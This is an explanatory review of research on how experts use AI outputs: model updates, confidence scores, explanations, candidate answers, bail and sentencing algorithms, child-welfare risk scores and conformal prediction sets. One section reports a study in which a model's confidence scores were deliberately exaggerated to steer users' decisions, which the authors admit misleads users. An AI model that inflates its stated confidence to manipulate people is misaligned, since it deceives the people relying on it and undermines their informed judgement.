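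| Version | Software alone | Dermatologist still distrusts it on feet | Dermatologist uses the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 180 | 192 | 192 |
| After the update | 190 | 182 | 196 |

After the change, the software gets ten more answers right, but the expert working with it gets ten fewer. She still overrules it on feet, where it no longer needs correcting, and follows it on faces, where it now does need correcting. She would do better to ignore what she learned about its earlier errors and copy every label.

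She will also take longer to learn the new rule than the old one. The updated program makes only ten errors in 200 lesions, so if she learns the correct diagnosis for a fifth of the lesions, she can expect to discover two of those errors. Developers could reduce the harm by checking each update for new errors on cases that the old version got right and telling users where those errors occur. Reporting a higher overall accuracy would only encourage her to keep trusting the software on lesions on the face.

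### Teaching with selected examples

If experts misuse labels because they don't know where the model errs, telling them should help them choose which labels to accept, not just change how many they accept.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes one way to teach people where an AI errs. The participant works through nine examples chosen to show how the AI's abilities compare with her own. For each, she either answers herself or defers to the AI before seeing its prediction, then sees both the prediction and the correct answer. Next she sees two similar examples and writes a sentence describing the kind of case they share, to help her decide when to defer in future. The screen can also show words typical of the example, such as "genus", "shrubs" and "flower" for one about plants.

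Selecting past errors to show the dermatologist addresses the shortage of feedback. At the rates in the first example, she learns of one error for every 50 lesions, so she would need about 250 lesions to see five. A teacher with a record of the software's past errors could show her five in a few minutes. Including similar cases addresses the problem of false patterns. If the software mislabels a mole on an older man's foot, she can't tell whether the mole's location or the man's age caused the error. Two more errors on the feet of young women would suggest that it was the location.

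Examples alone may not be enough. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment studied 50 examples before they started, but on average they gained nothing from the model. General training, such as the AI course that the physicians in Pakistan took, is not a substitute, because doctors can't learn from it where a particular program fails.

A fair test of selected examples would compare them with the same number of random examples, give feedback on both, and count separately how often people accept right and wrong labels. Otherwise, a gain could come from practice at the task, and a fall in over-reliance could come from general distrust after seeing the model make many mistakes, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies.

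The model's errors also limit how much a lesson can help. In the example with 200 lesions, a perfect lesson about feet gives the dermatologist 12 more correct answers than copying the software would. If the errors are random, no lesson helps. Someone also has to collect the model's errors and prepare new examples after every update, or the dermatologist will keep overruling the model on feet even when an update has fixed those errors.

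## Showing confidence scores or explanations beside the label

What experts learn about where a model errs goes out of date whenever the model is updated. A simpler remedy is for the software to show, beside each label, how likely the label is to be right or what it is based on. A dermatologist who sees "melanoma, 95%" on one mole and "melanoma, 60%" on the next doesn't have to work out which moles the software classifies reliably. But the lack of a confidence score can't be the whole problem, because the radiologists who saw a model's probabilities became no more accurate on average, and the online fact-checkers who saw them did about as well as the model alone.

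### Better-placed trust, same accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to use eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers practised on 20 people with feedback and then judged 40 more. Each time, they gave their own answer and then chose between it and the model's. Half of them also saw a confidence score, given as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers picked the cases so that high and low scores were equally common.

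Workers who saw no score used the model's answer about equally often regardless of its confidence. Those who saw the score used the answer more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and seemingly less often when it was below 60%. This held even for workers who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its answer. People evidently understood the scores and acted on them, but their final answers were no more accurate.

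Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the same cases being hard for both the workers and the model. The workers were right 65% of the time alone and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. Relying on your own judgment when the model's confidence is low helps only if you are better than the model on those cases, and these workers weren't. Where the model was confident, they mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers.

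The researchers tried to give some workers an advantage by pairing them with a model that lacked the most useful fact, marital status, and telling them so. This didn't change how often they switched. Knowing marital status can't have been much of an advantage, because the weaker model was still 83% accurate on a general test, compared with 84% for the full one. The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight groups, so it could have missed a modest gain.

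### A calibrated score that points the wrong way

An expert who knows things the model doesn't may still be unable to make the best use of its confidence scores. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that if a rational person's own suspicion or the model's score rises, and the other doesn't fall, she will be at least as willing to answer "melanoma" as before. They proved that in some situations no decision rule that meets this condition leads to the best possible decisions, even though the model's scores are perfectly calibrated and the person's own suspicions are a useful guide.

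In an invented example, a dermatologist sorts 240 lesions into suspicious and unsuspicious, and software gives each one either a 40% or a 60% chance of being melanoma.

| Her view | Software's score | Lesions | Melanomas | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuspicious | 40% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Suspicious | 40% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Unsuspicious | 60% | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Suspicious | 60% | 30 | 12 | 40% |

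The software is calibrated. Of the 150 lesions it scores at 40%, 60 are melanomas, as are 54 of the 90 it scores at 60%. But among the lesions the dermatologist finds suspicious, a higher score means a lower risk. Perhaps this is because the software analyzes only a photograph. When the score is high and she is also suspicious, the reason is often a dark crust that turns out to be harmless. She is suspicious of lower-scoring lesions because the patient says the mole has been growing, which a photograph can't show.

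She would get the most lesions right, 160, by answering "melanoma" in the two middle rows and "benign" in the other two. That would mean changing her answer on a suspicious mole from "melanoma" to "benign" because the software rated melanoma as *more* likely. The best common-sense rule gets 154 right: answer "melanoma" unless neither her own judgment nor the software's output points to it.

"Rational" has a narrow meaning here, because someone who knew the whole table could get all 160 right using the original scores. But she would have to discover the table from experience, and few people would think to look for a pattern like this one.

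Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the software's scores separately for each level of the user's own confidence, a technique called multicalibration. The dermatologist would first record how suspicious she was, and the software would then show 30%, 60%, 70% or 40%. These scores are aligned with her confidence, meaning that the risk is never lower when the score is higher and her suspicion is the same or greater. If she answers "melanoma" whenever the score is above 50%, she can get all 160 right.

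However, the software has now done the updating for her. Its score already takes her suspicion into account, so she should follow it. If she sees a score of 40% for a mole she finds suspicious and adjusts it upwards, she counts her own opinion twice. To calculate these scores, the hospital would also need a record of her past confidence and the true diagnoses.

To see whether alignment matters in practice, the researchers reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans on four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments and people's incomes. The higher the AI's score, the further participants moved towards "yes", whatever they had thought at first, as the common-sense rule implies. They did better than the AI alone only at identifying cities, the task on which its scores were best aligned with their confidence. This is weak evidence that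 alignment helps, because the tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

### Changing alignment in a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then varied alignment directly in an experiment with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the whole pile. The participant then stated their confidence, saw the AI's calibrated probability that the card was red, and could revise their guess.

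The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the badly aligned group, they favoured red cards when the pile had fewer reds than the AI's score implied, and black cards when it had more. At a given score, people therefore tended to be surer of red when red was less likely. A second group saw a fair sample and a third saw one skewed in the opposite direction, and alignment was better in both.

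When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the badly aligned group. This difference probably overstates the effect of alignment, because the AI disagreed less often with people in the badly aligned group, so they had fewer chances to correct themselves, however they interpreted the scores.

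A fourth group, which provides a cleaner comparison, saw the same kinds of misleading samples as the badly aligned group, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's scores using data from 302 other players. This group made the best final guess about two percentage points more often than the badly aligned group, though the evidence for this was strong only in rounds where their first guess was already the best one. The correction was partial, so a more thorough one might help more. In the worst case, a higher score still went with a 12-point lower chance of red, compared with 20 points before the correction.

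### Exaggerating the model's confidence

If people give a model's evidence too little weight, its designers could exaggerate the evidence to compensate. Suppose the dermatologist always gives the software's evidence half the weight it deserves. If the software estimates a 70% chance of melanoma, its evidence is worth about 0.85 in log-odds, but she adds only 0.42. If the screen instead shows about 84%, or 1.69 in log-odds, she adds half of that, which is the right amount.

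Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on the same four types of task, including paintings and incomes. Crowd workers answered by moving a pointer on a scale, saw advice they knew to be about 80% accurate, and could then move the pointer again. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. With unaltered advice, people moved the pointer about half the time. Their accuracy rose from 63.7% to 75.5% on paintings but only from 70.1% to 73.6% on incomes, so they would have done better by copying the advice.

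The researchers used these data to train one neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and another to predict how far that person would move. They then searched for the distortion of the confidence scores that the two networks predicted would give people the highest final accuracy. The distortion could raise the confidence shown, but couldn't change which answer the advice favoured. New participants who saw the exaggerated scores did better overall than those who saw the original scores.

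Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that this can mislead users and say their method isn't suitable for practical use. The participants never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the scores were inflated. A dermatologist would eventually find out, and Agarwal and colleagues' calculations for their fact-checkers suggest that the benefit would then disappear. She also needs an undistorted probability for other purposes, such as telling a patient how worried to be. The distortion inflates the scores of wrong labels as well as right ones, so it can correct how much weight she gives the software but adds no information about which labels to believe.

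### Explanations

In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations did not increase the gain from working with the model. An explanation might help where a score doesn't, because the expert can judge the reasons for herself, but in these experiments explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Zhang and colleagues hoped that an explanation would help people notice uncertain predictions. They showed nine workers a bar chart of how much each fact about a person pushed the model towards predicting a high or a low income. If no bar stood out, the worker might realize that the prediction was uncertain. The workers still accepted uncertain predictions about as often as confident ones, as did people without the chart. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026)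 reports a similar result. Its participants had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although the explanation made them more confident.

Explanations can nevertheless raise accuracy without helping anyone to spot an error. If there are two possible labels and an explanation makes people accept right and wrong ones more often by the same amount, accuracy changes by

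increase in acceptance × (2 × model's accuracy − 1)

If people accept a model's label in five percentage points more cases, their accuracy rises by 2.5 points when the model is right 75% of the time, but not at all when it is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to reinterpret Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, where explanations seemed to work. The model there was 87% accurate and people only 51%, so almost anything that made people agree with it more often would have helped.

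Telling people how the model reached its answer can have the same effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants had experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Everyone saw photographs, technical details and an overall verdict from GPT-5.1. Some also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the details alone. The researchers expected people to be more careful when these two verdicts disagreed.

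Showing the separate verdicts affected participants only when the two matched. It then raised acceptance of correct overall verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered rejection of wrong ones from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had selected the cars so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not its two verdicts matched. Participants had no reason to suspect this, since two matching opinions are usually better than one and they received no feedback that could have taught them otherwise. Still, both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes, so a buyer who treats them as independent opinions is double-counting, much as the radiologists did.

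Written reasons did somewhat better in this experiment. They made people more accurate, mainly because people accepted more correct verdicts, and didn't measurably reduce how often people rejected wrong ones. But the data don't show that reasons increased acceptance of correct verdicts more than of wrong ones. Participants who saw both the reasons and the separate verdicts were right 66.9% of the time, but would have scored 75% by always copying the model.

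An explanation may need to be checkable to be useful. Mishra and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let a person verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly found that people accepted fewer wrong routes through a maze when the routes were easier to check. Heatmaps may have reduced automation bias among inexperienced breast radiologists for the same reason, since a heatmap points to a spot that the radiologist can examine. A chart of a model's reasons for predicting someone's income gives a worker nothing to look up.

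### Two or three candidate answers

Software can also show the second most likely label. A dermatologist who sees both "melanoma" and "seborrhoeic keratosis" may recognize the second as correct when the first is wrong. These lists are simpler than prediction sets because they come with no guarantee of how often they contain the true answer.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested laypeople on 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had unusually low confidence. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. With this help, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions where the model's main answer was right, and from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong, though the smaller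 increase could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance. People adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the model's main answer was wrong, and they tended to discount the second suggestion when it was correct. But over-reliance should make people less accurate than they would have been alone, and these participants were no less accurate. Their accuracy could not fall much further, because they were already getting four in five of those questions wrong.

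In a larger follow-up, raters were less accurate on questions a model got wrong when they saw its candidate answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI systems, and took the most common answer among three raters. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, shuffled and shown without the model's confidence so that nobody could simply defer to its first choice. On questions Sonnet got wrong, the raters' accuracy was 36.7% without the candidates and 20.6% with them. On questions it got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the candidates.

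Raters often saw the correct answer among the candidates. On one set of questions about deceptive AI behaviour, Sonnet's first choice was sometimes wrong while another candidate was correct. In those cases, raters who picked from the list chose the correct candidate only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's first choice, so they must have found the wrong one more convincing, perhaps because of the reasons given with it.

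Some of the loss may not be due to the format. The researchers treat the comparison as observational rather than as proof of cause and effect. On some factual questions, the version of Sonnet that supplied the candidates couldn't search the web, but the version whose answers served as the standard could. Raters may have received worse suggestions on those questions.

### Evidence without a verdict

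Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Human-AI Complementarity* and removed the label. They built an AI system that checks whether a sentence written by a chatbot is accurate. It searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict with a confidence score. The system correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual online raters with no special training in fact-checking.

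The system was correct on 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, while the majority vote of several raters was correct on 71.3%. Low confidence therefore identified cases where people did better than the system, which it did not do in Zhang and colleagues' study. Nine groups of raters each received a different kind of help on these sentences, and a tenth group received none for comparison.

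Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that made them significantly more accurate overall. When the system's hidden verdict was right, raters with the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. In many of those cases, the quotations may still have been sound and the system may have erred only in the conclusion it drew from them.

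Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the system was right, but made raters significantly worse than unaided ones when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the verdict and its confidence score also did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong, even though every score was 62% or lower. Raters who saw the verdict alone did worse too, but the difference was not quite significant.

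Raters who saw two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", did no better or worse than raters without help. They had twice as much to read as any other group, and may have ignored the material. Search results without the selected quotations didn't help either, so the system seems to have helped by choosing what raters read.

In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than raters without help. An experienced dermatologist may be more like these practised raters than like the beginners.

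### Spotting errors or agreeing more

The table shows how each addition changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, when the model was right and when it was wrong. In the first two rows, everyone saw the model's label. The other rows compare people who had help with people who had none.

| What people saw | Study | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts from photographs and details | Mishra and colleagues | +4.9 | −6.1 |
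| Written reasons | Mishra and colleagues | +4.7 | −2.3 (not significant) |
| Two likeliest answers | Xu and colleagues | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
| Three shuffled answers | Shi and colleagues | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Search results and quotations | Jain and colleagues | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |

Separate verdicts only made people agree with the model more, and explanations usually do the same. Lists of candidate labels seem to help mostly when the model's first choice is right. Confidence scores help people distinguish reliable labels from unreliable ones, but this improves decisions only if the expert does better than the model on cases with low scores and notices what the score leaves out.

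Quotations seem most likely to help people judge the case itself, probably because they are facts about the case that a person can check, while a score or a list of verdicts is information about the model. For a dermatologist, the equivalent might be software that outlines an uneven border and shows similar moles with their biopsy results, but doesn't name a diagnosis. The evidence for quotations comes from laypeople checking sentences the AI was unsure about, and we don't know whether the same approach would help a specialist who can already see the border herself.

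## Overrides by judges and child-welfare screeners

In most experiments, researchers know the right answer to every case, and nobody suffers if a participant gets it wrong. Judges and child-protection workers who use models, by contrast, have information about a case that the model lacks, may have to answer for the outcome, and may have aims that the model's score doesn't measure. When they override a model, they may be giving its prediction too little weight, but they may also have a good reason.

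Mistaken overrides are also harder to identify, because a decision can prevent anyone from observing the outcome the model predicted. If a bail judge detains a defendant whom a model recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. The judge can see evidence of her mistakes only among the defendants she releases.

### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. For each defendant, the judge received a report that recommended release or detention and gave two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for being arrested for a new crime. Judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54%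 of those it recommended detaining.

A judge might override the algorithm just because she is more lenient or stricter than its designers. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of her defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among them with the rate among the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends.

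The second rate includes some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate it. They did this by comparing lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random. Suppose that judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct from 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it from 13%. Extending that trend gives an estimate of 14% if every low-scoring defendant were released. These percentages are invented, but the figures in the table come from the study.

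| Group released | Share of all defendants | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those the judges released | 83% | 15.9% |
| Those the algorithm recommended releasing | 84.5% | 13.8% (estimated) |
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% (estimated) |

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate (standard error 6 percentage points), and they report the same share in the version published in 2025. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 points.

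The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random. This estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. In the table, the gap between the judges' misconduct rate and the rate for everyone is only slightly larger than the latter's standard error (1.0).

These judges also had less information to add than many professionals do. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. A doctor who has examined a patient or knows the clinical history may have better grounds for overriding a model.

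### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half (correlation 0.64, after allowing for noise), so the differences between judges weren't just luck.

The data were too noisy to identify the best judges individually, so the researchers compared two groups. They called a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This generous definition probably included some judges who did worse than the algorithm, but the misconduct rate for the high-skill group as a whole was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's. The rate for the low-skill group was 3.5 points above it.

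High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm left out. Low-skill judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a good predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors, such as being a threat to a victim, which do predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, low-skill judges reported giving more weight to race, and high-skill judges to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

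Low-skill judges also overreacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates didn't measurably change.

Some of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better predictions. They more often required drug treatment or supervision, while low-skill judges more often set money bail. If treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct than one who doesn't, even if both release the same people.

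Years of experience didn't distinguish the groups. Of eight traits the researchers examined, only a background in law enforcement was significantly related to skill, and former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Even if none of the eight traits were related to skill, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would look significant by accident.

### Blame for an override that goes wrong

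Angelova and colleagues could treat most of these overrides as errors because the law gives bail judges a single aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. But a judge may also worry about what will happen to her if she overrides the algorithm and it turns out to be right. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) works out how this worry would affect someone whose beliefs are entirely correct.

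Let *D* be the cost of detaining a person who would have behaved well, and *R* the cost of releasing one who commits misconduct. To minimize the expected cost, a judge should detain a defendant if his probability of misconduct is above

*D* / (*D* + *R*)

If the algorithm recommends detention and she releases him anyway, misconduct costs her an extra amount, *B*, in blame. She will now detain him if the probability is above

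*D* / (*D* + *R* + *B*)

Suppose a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention, so the first threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If blame makes a wrongful release twice as bad, the second threshold is 1/9, or 11%. A judge who has weighed all the evidence correctly and puts the risk at 15% would release the defendant without a recommendation, but will detain him if the algorithm recommends it. She hasn't overweighted anything, even though her decision looks like the over-reliance that laboratory studies find. Training her to judge the algorithm's accuracy better wouldn't change her decision.

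If an expert correctly understands a model's output and cares only about being right, the output can't lower her accuracy on average. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when experts also care about blame, there are situations in which any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. They suggest that designers recommend the cautious option less often, or give no recommendation when the algorithm is unsure. If judges faced no extra blame in cases without a recommendation, a well-chosen policy of this kind would do at least as well as the judge or the algorithm alone.

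Judges are probably blamed more for releasing a dangerous person than for jailing a harmless one. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a judge who jails a harmless person may face no scrutiny, because nobody sees how the person would have behaved if released. The missing outcomes that make overrides hard to study therefore also protect judges from scrutiny when they override a recommendation to release.

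Blame seems to affect real decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to judges by reducing their liability.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. An approaching election doesn't make an algorithm more accurate, so a change in the judges' beliefs about it probably doesn't explain the shift.

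### Leniency in Virginia's courts

Sentencing judges have more aims than bail judges. They may want to punish people in proportion to their guilt as well as prevent further crimes. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies involving drugs, theft or fraud. The score predicts whether a person will be convicted of another felony within three years of release, and people below a cut-off count as low-risk.

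Judges responded only partly to the score. In their online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac report that defendants just above the low-risk cut-off received sentences about 1.75 months longer than those just below it. The average sentence was 10.7 months. The link between predicted risk and sentence length became about a quarter stronger after the scores came into use. But the share of eligible defendants who went to jail or prison didn't detectably change, though it would have fallen by about 19 percentage points if judges had given every low-risk defendant no time behind bars. Reoffending didn't detectably change either.

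The researchers also looked at which defendants received longer or shorter sentences than others with the same risk score. The figures below compare defendants who also had the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, and adjust for differences between judges.

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Young | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 7% shorter |
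| Black | 12% longer |

Youth tends to raise a defendant's predicted risk because young people are more likely to reoffend, but a judge may also consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. If she gives him a short sentence despite a high score, she may fully accept the prediction and still think he deserves leniency. An experimenter who evaluated her decisions only by who reoffended would record under-reliance on the score.

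Other departures are harder to defend. Black defendants received longer sentences, and the gap barely changed when the researchers controlled for a second risk score they had built with race as a predictor. A difference in predicted reoffending therefore doesn't explain the gap. These comparisons also don't show how much the judges were reacting to the original score, since the same differences would appear if they had ignored it and sentenced as they always had.

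The score was a weak predictor of reoffending. A person who reoffended had a higher score than one who didn't only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' own model, which used more information, reached 59%. Even a judge who cared only about reoffending would have had reason to give the score limited weight.

### Hotline workers and faulty scores

People who answer child-protection hotlines must decide within minutes which reports to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who saw a risk score for each report. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval.

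The screeners may not have known that the software was faulty. If a family's records and the caller's account suggest little danger, a screener may decide against a visit whatever the score. Her resistance keeps some errors from affecting families, whether or not she knows about the fault. But the screeners resisted the wrong scores only partly, so those scores still affected some decisions.

Screeners can also have good reason to override a correct score. In an invented example, a team has time to visit only one of two families.

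| Family | Risk score (1 to 20) | Chance of serious harm without a visit | Chance of serious harm with a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, whose caseworker came last week | 20 | 12% | 11% |
| B, unknown to the agency | 6 | 7% | 3% |

The team should visit family B, because a visit there prevents four times as much harm. The score predicts how much danger a child is in, but the team needs to know how much difference a visit would make. Anyone who compared the decisions with the scores would still count two overrides, and if a child in family A later came to harm, the score would even seem to have been right.

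### A tool that improved decisions without raising agreement

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in a large Colorado county that shows agreement rates can be misleading. The trial covered 4,681 children reported by callers between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers read each report and decided together whether to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the likelihood that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The tool made no recommendation, and the teams consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

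Teams with and without the tool investigated about 30% of the children, and neither group was much more likely to investigate children with high scores than children with low ones. Judging only by how often their decisions agreed with the scores, the teams that had the tool appear to have ignored it.

Yet children whose teams had the tool went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (*p* = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (*p* = 0.046). Both results are only borderline significant, and the researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not how to combine them.

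Hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigates, so Grimon and Mills had outcomes for both decisions, which the bail researchers lacked. But an investigation can prevent an injury, so a child's good health after a visit doesn't prove that the visit was unnecessary. To find out whether teams chose better with the tool, the researchers looked at children whom the teams had decided not to investigate. These children came to less harm when the team had the tool, which suggests that teams with the tool were choosing safer children not to investigate. When teams had the tool, investigators, who didn't see the scores, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it.

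The difference was clearest among children with the highest score, 20, whom teams chose not to investigate. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams didn't have the tool, and about 0.1 above when they did. Teams declined to investigate high-scoring children about as often with the tool as without it, but they seem to have chosen much better which high scores to override when they could see them.

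The score summarized family histories that workers could already look up, and it didn't use the new allegation. When teams had the tool, their notes more often mentioned custody, siblings and whether something had changed. Grimon and Mills think the summary freed workers to concentrate on the new report in light of the family's past, though they can't rule out that seeing any score just reminded workers to consider it. The benefits were almost entirely in complex cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

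Grimon and Mills conclude that workers and the algorithm together did better than either alone. Their trial directly supports only the comparison with workers alone, because no group of families had decisions made by the algorithm alone. They estimated what the algorithm alone would have achieved by assuming that workers would have investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, and by making other assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Under realistic assumptions about the effects of an investigation, workers with the algorithm did better than this estimate, but the difference could be due to chance.

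They also suggest that the tool worked well partly because it left the current allegation for the workers to assess, so the teams always had important information that the score didn't reflect. A radiologist given a prediction based on the X-ray in front of her, by contrast, can easily count the same evidence twice. The trial didn't compare this tool with one that also used the allegation, so we don't know how much leaving it out helped.

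## Systems that do not ask the expert for an update

Most of the systems described so far leave the expert to decide how much a model's output should change her mind. A designer can remove that decision in two ways while still relying on her to judge cases. The software can use the model's scores to limit which answers she may give, or the institution can decide in advance which cases go to her and which go to the model.

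### How to build a prediction set

A prediction set is a short list of labels, and in the compulsory version the expert must choose her answer from it. Designers usually build the lists with conformal prediction, which works with any classifier that scores every label.

Suppose a clinic wants its lists to contain the true diagnosis 95% of the time. It has 99 photographs of lesions with known diagnoses, none of which the developer used to train the classifier.

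1. For each photograph, the clinic takes the score from 0 to 1 that the classifier gave the true diagnosis, and subtracts it from 1. The worse the classifier did, the higher the result.
2. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and uses the 95th as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.92.
3. For a new lesion, the software does the same subtraction for every label. It keeps the labels with a result of 0.92 or less, which are those the classifier scored at 0.08 or more.
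4. The dermatologist chooses one of the labels that remain.

If the classifier gives "mole" 0.70, "melanoma" 0.25 and "keratosis" 0.05, she can choose between the first two. If it gives "mole" 0.97, "mole" is her only option, so the software has in effect made the decision.

In symbols, the set for a case *x* is

C(*x*) = { *y* : 1 − *f*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *q* }

where *f*(*x*, *y*) is the classifier's score for label *y*. The cut-off *q* is the *k*-th lowest result from *m* held-out cases, with *k* equal to (*m* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The designer chooses α, the share of sets that may miss the truth. Here *m* is 99 and α is 0.05, so *k* is 95.

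*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If the new lesion comes from the same population as the other 99, the result for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. So in 95% of cases it is among the lowest 95, which puts the true label on the list. This holds however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier produces longer lists.

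### Containing the truth and narrowing the choice

An expert who must choose from a prediction set is wrong whenever the set leaves out the true label. Suppose she is 80% accurate alone and the set contains the true label in 95% of cases. Her total accuracy is then 95% of her accuracy on those cases, so she gains only if she gets more than 0.80/0.95 = 84.2% of them right. If having fewer labels to choose from helps her get 88% of them right, her total accuracy is 83.6%.

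The designer can make the lists longer so that they include the true label more often, but longer lists make the expert's choice harder. The third column of the table is invented.

| Sets that contain the truth | Accuracy she needs on them to break even | Accuracy she reaches on them | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80.8% | 82% | 81.2% |
| 95% | 84.2% | 88% | 83.6% |
| 80% | 100% | 97% | 77.6% |

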